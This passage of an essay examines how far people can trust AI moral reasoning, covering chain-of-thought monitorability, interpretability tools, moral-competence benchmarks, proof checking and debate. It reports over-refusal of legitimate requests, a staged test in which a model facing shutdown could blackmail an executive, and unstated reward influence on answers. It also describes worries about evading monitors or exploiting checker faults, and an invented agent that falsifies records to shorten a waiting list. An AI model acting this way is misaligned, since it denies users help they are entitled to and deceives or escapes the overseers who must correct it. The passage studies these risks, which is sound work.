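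Samway and colleagues had found a similar shift in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025). They classified what models wrote about more than 600 trolley problems, which typically ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The models' chains of thought tended to appeal to duties, while the explanations they gave afterwards appealed more to consequences. This study sorted reasons by moral theory and the later one sorted arguments by structure, so their percentages are not comparable. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that both studies found a shift in the same direction using different methods.

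One weakness of the 2026 study is that only Claude labelled the type of argument in each text, and it might have labelled the same text differently on a second reading. That could account for some of the mismatches, though random errors would not make appeals to consequences more common in the justifications. Another weakness is that Claude and GPT-5.4 each judged their own arguments, and GPT-5.4 got the highest average score. GPT-5.4 marked Claude's defences about as harshly as Claude did, so Claude's low marks probably do not come from judging itself.

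A more serious problem is that, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had only the developers' summaries of the reasoning, and other researchers have found that such summaries can misrepresent the original. Even with the full chain of thought, the study compares one text with another. If the two give different reasons, at least one is incomplete, but even if they agree, both may leave out what drove the verdict.

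### Who gets to read the chain of thought

A hospital may not be able to read its system's chain of thought at all. In the tests by Henselmans and colleagues, four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) returned readable reasoning. Anthropic and Google provided summaries, and OpenAI returned GPT-5.4's reasoning encrypted, so nobody outside the company could compare it with the model's justification.

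OpenAI has a safety argument for hiding its models' reasoning from users. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company tries to train models on the results of their reasoning without judging the reasoning itself. Training then doesn't directly reward a chain of thought for looking good, and OpenAI's staff can search it for signs of bad aims. If users could read it, the company would come under pressure to make it presentable. Pachocki says this was the main reason for hiding the chain of thought of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that a lesser reason was to stop others from training their own models on it.

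Hiding an AI system's reasoning from its users may keep that reasoning more honest for the developer, but a hospital using the system then has to trust the developer to read it. A developer looking for sabotage may also have no reason to check whether the system based its ranking of liver transplant patients on fairness.

Developers have good reason to value this access. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only what a model does and answers. But Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

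- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, to other AI systems and to software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki published the essay three days after the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a long chapter on monitorability, roughly how well people can detect what a model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers also think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible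 text. She notes that Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to report such changes.

A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its concerns about evasion came largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. But when people can see less of a model's reasoning, they have less evidence that its good behaviour comes from good aims.

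Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Models that predict text better can reason more without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what the chain contains. OpenAI calls these measures of monitorability imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. In late 2025 Korbak said that models struggled to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to, but that is now less safe to assume.

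### Putting internal states into words

If a model's own account is unreliable or unavailable, researchers can study its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that turn activations into words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average value of this error:

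error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. If h were the numbers 3 and 5 and ĥ were 3 and 4, the error would be 0² + 1² = 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The descriptions must therefore carry a good deal of information about the activations.

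In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code implying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the tool's descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, turned the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, and this adjustment had a larger effect than a random one. This is good evidence that, in this very simple case, the tool had found an influence on the answer that the model had not stated.

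The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, the tool might name a source when describing a text about Korean historical records, though the text never mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several words. The researchers can check a claim about the text against the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model believes.

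Better reconstruction does not ensure that a description's claims are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation even if some of its claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour, and proposes a different training method to limit them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these autoencoders could reveal that a hint had misled a model, among other tasks. Performance improved early in training, but longer training made some results worse.

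Gurnee and colleagues developed the other tool, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words the model never writes.

For example, researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" before the model wrote "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model wrote "6". The pattern was therefore part of how the model reached its answer.

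The lens can also cast doubt on apparently ethical conduct. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down but never did. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its restraint may have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, and not only on a judgment that blackmail is wrong, but suppressing the patterns might also have disrupted the model in other ways.

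In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model was then dishonest less often, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" during the tasks. Developers may therefore be able to bring a model's conduct closer to the reasons it states. That would give stated reasons some of the value that Peters found in human ones, but a hospital would still need evidence that the training had worked in its own system.

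### From an active word to a moral reason

Neither tool can yet show that a moral verdict is based on moral considerations. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so it might show "fair" but not "waiting time should only break ties". The patterns it detects also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Anthropic removed them, the model could no longer reason in several steps, but it still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If the system also ranks patients largely without these patterns, the lens could miss most of what determines the ranking.

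Henselmans and colleagues similarly think that this kind of research in general can trace some causes inside smaller models but cannot confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

Suppose engineers apply the lens to the liver case, find "fair" among the active words, and see A move ahead when they suppress the pattern linked to that word. The pattern might track whether A is getting a fair turn, or only the word "fair" in the hospital's policy. To find out, they would have to remove the word from the policy and, separately, change how long A has waited, then check which edit affects the ranking.

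## Testing moral competence through answers and conduct

The doctors can edit a file and run the hospital's system on it again to see whether the ranking changes. They can do this without an engineer or access to the system's activations, so it works even when the vendor keeps the reasoning secret. They can also ask the system moral questions and compare its answers with what it does.

Good answers alone are weak evidence of moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, many people in recent studies preferred an AI system's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university, says in response that a model can perform well without understanding.

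### Competence and imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, May and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Similarly, a trainee who always copies the senior surgeon performs well without being competent, and stops performing well when the senior surgeon is away.

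An imitation of moral reasoning can give the same answers as the real thing, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. Language models' training data includes experts' moral test questions and what people wrote about the answers, so a model may only be repeating something from that data.

A single case can also involve many considerations, and their importance depends on the context. In an example from UAB Reporter, people usually condemn lying to one's spouse but accept it as part of a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Moral views also vary between cultures and between areas of life, so testers cannot treat one community's answers as correct for everyone. Haas and colleagues suggest that particular cultures may need separate tests.

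They propose adversarial tests, which try to make an imitator fail, and confirming tests, which look for positive signs that a model responds to the right considerations. Adversarial questions should be new to the model, such as their question about artificial insemination and very unusual family ties. Testers should also vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer briefly in their own words. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but says future ones might.

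### Two edits to a patient's file

Suppose the file says that patient A is sicker, has waited longer and would live six years with the new liver, while B would live fifteen. The system ranks B first. The doctors run the unchanged file twenty times to learn how often the ranking varies when nothing in the file has changed. Then they move B's admission from a Monday to a Tuesday, which should not affect the ranking. Finally, they restore the original file and cut B's expected survival to four years. A is now ahead on need, waiting time and survival, so A should come first however one weighs the three.

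| After changing the day | After cutting B's survival | What the doctors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| B still first | A first | The system responds to survival and, in this case, ignores the day |
| B still first | B still first | Something other than need, waiting time and survival keeps B ahead |
| A first | A first | The system may respond to survival, but an irrelevant detail can also change the result |
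| A first | B still first | The ranking follows an irrelevant detail and ignores a relevant one |

The result in the top row is encouraging but far from proof of competence. A system that ranks patients by survival alone would produce the same result while ignoring need, so the doctors would have to change the other considerations too. An imitation might also pass if the case resembles ones in its training data. The more unfamiliar combinations the system handles well, the less likely it is to be repeating memorized answers. If an imitation responded to every relevant consideration and nothing else, in new cases as well as old ones, the hospital would have little reason to care that it was an imitation.

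### Tidy stories and noisy ones

Moral test cases usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that show what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps AI models.

The researchers gave 12 published stories to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why each mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The study's estimates imply that GPT-4o's list of relevant features would beat the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

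For a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, removed the loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and the estimated chance of its answer beating the human answer was about 41 per cent. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else.

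The study was small, and much newer models have since come out. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best human answer to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. The second set of stories was new as well as noisy, so the models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory rather than because of the added details. Either weakness would matter in a hospital, where the patients are new and their files are full of irrelevant facts.

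### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested moral reasoning on a much larger scale. For 1,000 dilemmas, experts wrote and weighted marking criteria, such as whether an answer lists the people affected. Another AI model then decided whether each answer met each criterion. Two answers with opposite verdicts can both score well, as in the cross-examinations by Henselmans and colleagues.

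Leading models scored roughly 60 to 75 per cent. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's research group, MINT, reports that models averaged 77.5 per cent on the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent on those about logical reasoning. Chiu and colleagues also found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about morality. This counts against assuming that a system better than people at most other things will also be better at ethics.

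In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the scores make the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed what a good answer should contain, while the models had to write an answer. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked three leading models to write marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

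Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the experts' criteria. MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that describe what most good answers would include, but 44 per cent of the criteria were too specific. Some asked for two things at once, so an answer that made the main point could still fail. After Zhu and Lazar had AI models rewrite these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

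This is good evidence that models know which considerations people regard as relevant, but weaker evidence that they use those considerations well. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent of the experts' points when it wrote a list, although its actual answers scored only 54 per cent. A list can mention need, waiting time and survival without showing which should decide the case. Scores also rose partly because a more general criterion is easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar add that nobody has tested people on the task the models were set, so the human-level score is unknown.

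### Distractions

Lazar's group also returned to the problem of irrelevant details in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 short cases about concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from personal relationships to public institutions. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without a distraction, which was an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or the record of another conversation.

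A program then turned each list into numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the two lists were. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold for all eight models.

Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, had reached a more worrying result. According to Zhu and Lazar, the study found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The two findings are compatible because Shaw and colleagues told models to reply with only a letter or a short verdict, while the other study asked for a list of features. A model might list the same considerations after a sad story but weigh them differently. The hospital should therefore check whether distractions change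 the ranking itself.

Comparing a model's answers with one another doesn't require a human or machine to mark them. But a model that overlooks the same consideration every time gets a perfect score. A measure of overall similarity could also miss it when an answer leaves out a single item that ought to decide the case.

Lazar argues that written cases have another limitation, because whoever condenses a real situation into a few hundred words has already largely decided what matters. His group has labelled 190 video clips to test models on less tidy material, but has no human results for comparison. A patient's file is also selective. If it lists A's two missed appointments but not the bus strike that caused them, the system might treat A as unreliable.

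### Ladders of choices

A competent system should keep its verdict when nothing relevant changes and move it in the right direction when something does. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the second ability with ladders of seven statements. Each statement describes a somewhat better case than the one below it. In a hospital, the lowest statement might describe a treatment that gives a patient one extra year, and the highest a treatment that gives twenty.

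The models chose between each rung and a fixed alternative 20 times, with the order of the two options reversed in half of the trials. If p₁ is how often a model picks the lowest rung over the alternative, and p₇ is how often it picks the highest, a coherent model should satisfy:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

Suppose a model prefers five extra years to some alternative in 60 per cent of trials, but prefers ten extra years to the same alternative in only 40 per cent. If it agrees that ten years are better than five, its choices are inconsistent.

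When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the higher one 97 per cent of the time on average. But across 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, only about 60 per cent of the sequences rose without a fall. The figure was 10 per cent for a model trained only to predict text, and 80 per cent for the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

This is a strict test, since one small dip is enough to fail a sequence, and most sequences did tend upwards. Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest version's score from 25 to 58 per cent, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 80 to 71 per cent. With reasoning on, the models were coherent in 89 per cent of sequences about life and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom.

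A model that ignores the rungs altogether also passes the test. If it always picks the alternative, its results form a flat line, which never falls. Sometimes that is reasonable, because the alternative may be better than every rung. But the results for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so it may have scored high partly because it didn't respond to the differences between rungs. The hospital would want to see B's chances of coming first fall at some point as B's expected survival gets shorter.

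### Predicting the next verdict

Coherence matters most when the rationale is hidden. Suppose the hospital reviews 200 rankings in which one patient was sicker and the other would live longer with the liver. The system chose the patient who would live longer whenever the difference was more than eight years, and otherwise chose the sicker one. The doctors can predict that it will choose B over A, because B would live nine years longer.

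If such predictions keep coming true, the doctors have learned what policy the system follows in effect, even though they have never seen its reasoning. They can then ask whether eight years is the right cutoff. When a prediction fails, they know which case to investigate. But if the system is incoherent, the doctors can infer little about its next verdict from the past 200, so approving of every one would not justify trusting it with patient 201.

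Lazar makes the related point that a language model can easily justify either side of a single problem, but justifications that fit together across many problems are harder to produce. If a model's stated reasons fit together and match its choices, people can be more confident that those reasons predict what it will do. Peters argued that people who give a reason tend to stand by it later, and a coherence test is a way to check whether a machine does the same.

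Ajayi and colleagues hold that trust requires values that are reasonable as well as coherent. A system that always favoured rich patients would be coherent but still bad, though its predictability would at least make the bias easy to detect.

A model that is coherent in familiar cases may also be incoherent in unfamiliar ones. Lazar suspects that training gives models coherent preferences mainly on subjects close to those it covered, though his group has yet to test this. A model's stated principles are also a poor substitute for a record of its verdicts. MINT cites research on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which the values the models endorsed in the abstract had almost no relation to their judgements about particular cases. In people, the relation was modest but clearly stronger. Those models are old, but the hospital should still judge its system's approach to fairness by its rankings rather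 than by its answers to a questionnaire.

### Saying and doing

Most of these experiments test what Lazar calls analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons. Practical competence is the ability to act on them, and as Dung argued, a system could have the first without the second.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found signs of a gap between answers and conduct. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In most of them the rule did not deserve obedience, for example because it was unjust, the people who imposed it had no authority to, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair and a good adviser would refuse.

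Together, 18 versions of current models helped with 25 per cent of the requests about rules that did not deserve to be obeyed and with 4 per cent of the control cases. They therefore treated the two kinds of request somewhat differently, but usually refused even the justified ones. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with no more than 11 per cent of the justified requests. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent, but also with a third of the requests that it should have refused, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the two kinds apart.

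In more than half of their refusals in the justified cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise what is wrong with a rule and refuse anyway. That may be too strong, because a model counted as discussing the question even if it decided in favour of the rule, and human reviewers thought the AI judge credited models with such discussion too readily. The models may also have refused some requests for other reasons, since many called for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands. But they refused about 60 per cent of the requests that did not call for such knowledge.

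The gap could do more harm in a system that acts by itself. Suppose the hospital also lets its system manage the waiting list and tells it to shorten the average wait. A doctor asks whether it would be wrong to record a patient as unreachable without ringing them, and the system answers yes. Later, while working through the list, it does this to a patient whose long wait is raising the average.

The system's answer was right, but it did not predict what the system would do. The system may have known that the act was wrong without this affecting what it did, or the question may never have come up during the task. The case is invented, but Kilov and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that models can discuss moral concepts without applying them consistently when they make decisions.

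Conduct in a test can mislead too, because a system may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done so in Anthropic's staged blackmail scenario.

If the doctors ask the hospital's system whether it is fair to favour richer patients, it will almost certainly answer no. They should also give it pairs of files that differ only in signs of wealth and see which patient it ranks first. The files should look ordinary and arrive in the usual way, and someone should make sure that no invented patient delays a real one.

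### Could the tests mark down a better morality?

In all these tests, people decided which details were relevant. Someone who wrote a similar test in 1750 might have listed a horse's pain among the irrelevant details and marked down any reasoner who gave it weight. A system with a better morality than ours could fail our tests in the same way.

MoReBench is a mild example. Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points unique to the models' lists as points unique to the experts' lists. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and it is debatable whether those are moral considerations. But the models also raised deception and manipulation far more often than the experts did. Under the original marking scheme, a model could not earn credit for a point the experts had left out.

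Some tests avoid this objection because they compare a system only with itself. In the ladder experiment, a model ranks ten extra years above five, then chooses as if five were better. A superior morality would not explain this, because the model contradicts its own ranking. Nor would it explain why a system reverses its verdict when someone swaps the order of the options. Wherever moral standards come from, any reasoner must treat some things as relevant and others as irrelevant. If its verdict depends on something its own standards count as irrelevant, it has made a mistake by those standards.

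This reply cannot protect patients from a system whose values are consistent but terrible, so the hospital also needs standards of its own, which need not be narrow. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements. Lazar instead asks whether an answer is well reasoned and falls within the range that a society with many moral outlooks could accept. A system somewhat wiser than its testers could pass this test, but a radically wiser one might give answers outside that range.

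Testers can also mistake a real distinction for an inconsistency. Suppose the doctors listed B's postcode as irrelevant, but the ranking changes with it only when B lives more than five hours away. The postcode may matter after all, because a donated liver does not keep for long. If the effect is consistent, it could reflect a good reason or a prejudice, and the doctors can investigate which. If it appears or disappears depending on how the file is worded, it does not reflect a good reason that the doctors missed.

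## Checking a conclusion one could not have reached

Step 4 of the argument for deferring to the hospital's AI system is that humans can judge only reasoning they understand. The tests with edited files partly avoid this problem, because people use them to judge how the system behaves. In some fields, people can go further and confirm a conclusion they could never have reached themselves, even if they cannot follow the reasoning that led to it.

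### Finding and checking

To find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, someone working by hand might divide it by each prime number in turn, and 23 of them would fail before 89 worked. If a machine answers "89 and 97", a person can confirm it with a single multiplication, without knowing whether the machine tried every prime, used a shortcut or guessed. The difference in difficulty between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get larger, and much of the encryption on the internet has relied on it.

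Other claims are harder to check. Suppose the machine's answer is that 8,641 has no such factors. This is true, but no single multiplication shows it, and a person without further theory would have to try all 24 primes up to 92. A machine can prove that something exists by producing it, but it can't prove in this way that something doesn't exist. "B has the strongest claim to the liver" is also harder to check, because it means that no other patient has a stronger claim.

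### A proof that nobody has read through

Mathematicians establish such claims by proof. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Under one rule, for example, "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". A clerk who knew only this rule could apply it correctly without knowing what P and Q were about.

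Philosophers have argued about machine-checked mathematics since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, and a computer worked through them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could look it over and see that it was right. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, much as a physicist's conclusions depend on instruments.

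Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admired a genius called Simon so much that they accepted "Simon says" in place of any argument too long for them to follow. He thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers. Doctors who accept the liver ranking only because the system produced it are in the Martians' position. A proof checker would let the Martians check Simon's proofs instead of trusting him. It is a fairly small program that people can examine, and it does not have to find the proof, so it can check even a very obscure one if Simon writes down every step.

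The most dramatic example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. Under the hypothesis, their distribution never strays too far from an expected pattern (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

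The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not an altered version. Two independent programs compared them.
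4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, including some that outsiders wrote in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth check needed more than one program because checkers can have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen a system do this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a new checker anyway. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the Riemann proof could now be wrong only if every checker were mistaken.

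Step 4 is therefore false of reasoning as well as verdicts, because people have vetted every inference in an argument that nobody can understand as a whole. They still had to understand the theorem's statement and why they could trust the proof checkers. If Mathlib had defined the hypothesis wrongly, a flawless proof would have established a different theorem, and no proof checker would have detected the error.

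A readable explanation beside the code can also be misleading. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of a result about fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced, did not correspond to the written proof. A hospital could be misled in the same way if it verified a system's calculation and assumed that it had also verified the reasons printed underneath.

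### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Part of the reason is the proof's length. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years, though Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

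Mathematicians understand the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can rise over long stretches of the number line. If the hypothesis were false, those sums would exceed the limit somewhere, and a symmetry in the equations completes the proof. Experts can therefore follow why the hypothesis is true if the estimate is, but they have not yet absorbed the details of the estimate, which draws on a great deal of modern number theory.

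That may change. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them and puts this proof last, but adds that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. People may learn ideas from the longer proof too, as grandmasters did from AlphaZero's games.

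Some philosophers think that a proof without understanding lacks something essential. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians don't have to take anyone's word for a theorem with an ordinary proof, because each of them could in principle work through the proof alone. They think proofs should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, understanding. Sanderson wants universities to give credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from.

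They are right that the Lean code leaves mathematicians without much of what they wanted, but "empty" goes too far. Yates notes that hundreds of published results begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them are now theorems, whether or not anyone understands the estimate. People can also run the checkers on their own computers, so they don't have to take Claude's word for it. A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a broader hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

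If the doctors knew that B should come first without knowing why, they could decide whom to operate on but could not explain the decision to A.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Lean needs every step written in a formal language, but people argue about livers in ordinary language. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for ordinary language in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements, which can attack what the other has said. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hope that lying in such a debate is harder than exposing a lie.

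Debate could help a judge decide, for example, whether 8,641 is prime. If one debater says that it is, the other can win at once by naming a factor, which the judge can check with a single multiplication. If a capable opponent with every reason to name a factor can't, the judge has good grounds for believing that the number is prime.

Longer debates can handle more complicated claims. Suppose a system says that 1,024 earlier patients like B lived a total of 12,288 years after their transplants, an average of 12 each. The judge has no time to add up the records. An opponent who knows that the total is false asks the system for separate totals for the first and second halves of the list. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false. The opponent picks a half with a false total and asks the system to split it again. After ten rounds, only one patient is left, and the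 judge can check the number given for that patient against the patient's file.

Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a judge who can carry out only a moderate number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With a single adviser who supplies evidence, this judge can settle the questions in a class called NP, such as whether a number has a factor below 100. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

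The result depends heavily on optimal play, because the opponent must know which half of the list is false. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. If the opponent can say only that the argument is wrong somewhere, the judge has little basis for a decision.

Experiments with debate have been fairly encouraging. Irving and colleagues began with a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 per cent when two debaters had chosen them. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and judges, with questions about long stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who might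 be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent.

In these story experiments, the judges lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting the text. The doctors, however, may have B's whole file and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. But compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped them only when they had not seen the text. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

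Henselmans and colleagues point out that debate experiments usually assign one debater the wrong answer, and that models argue less persuasively for a wrong answer and are prone to concede. Part of debate's success may therefore come from how poorly models defend wrong answers.

### Persuasive advisers

A judge who hears only one side has less protection against being misled. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a common form of training that rewards models for answers people approve of. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes to check the answers accepted more of the wrong ones. The share they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for computer programs.

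Models can also be persuasive on matters of opinion. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate social and political issues online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Henselmans and colleagues cite newer work in which leading systems were more persuasive in live exchanges than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win.

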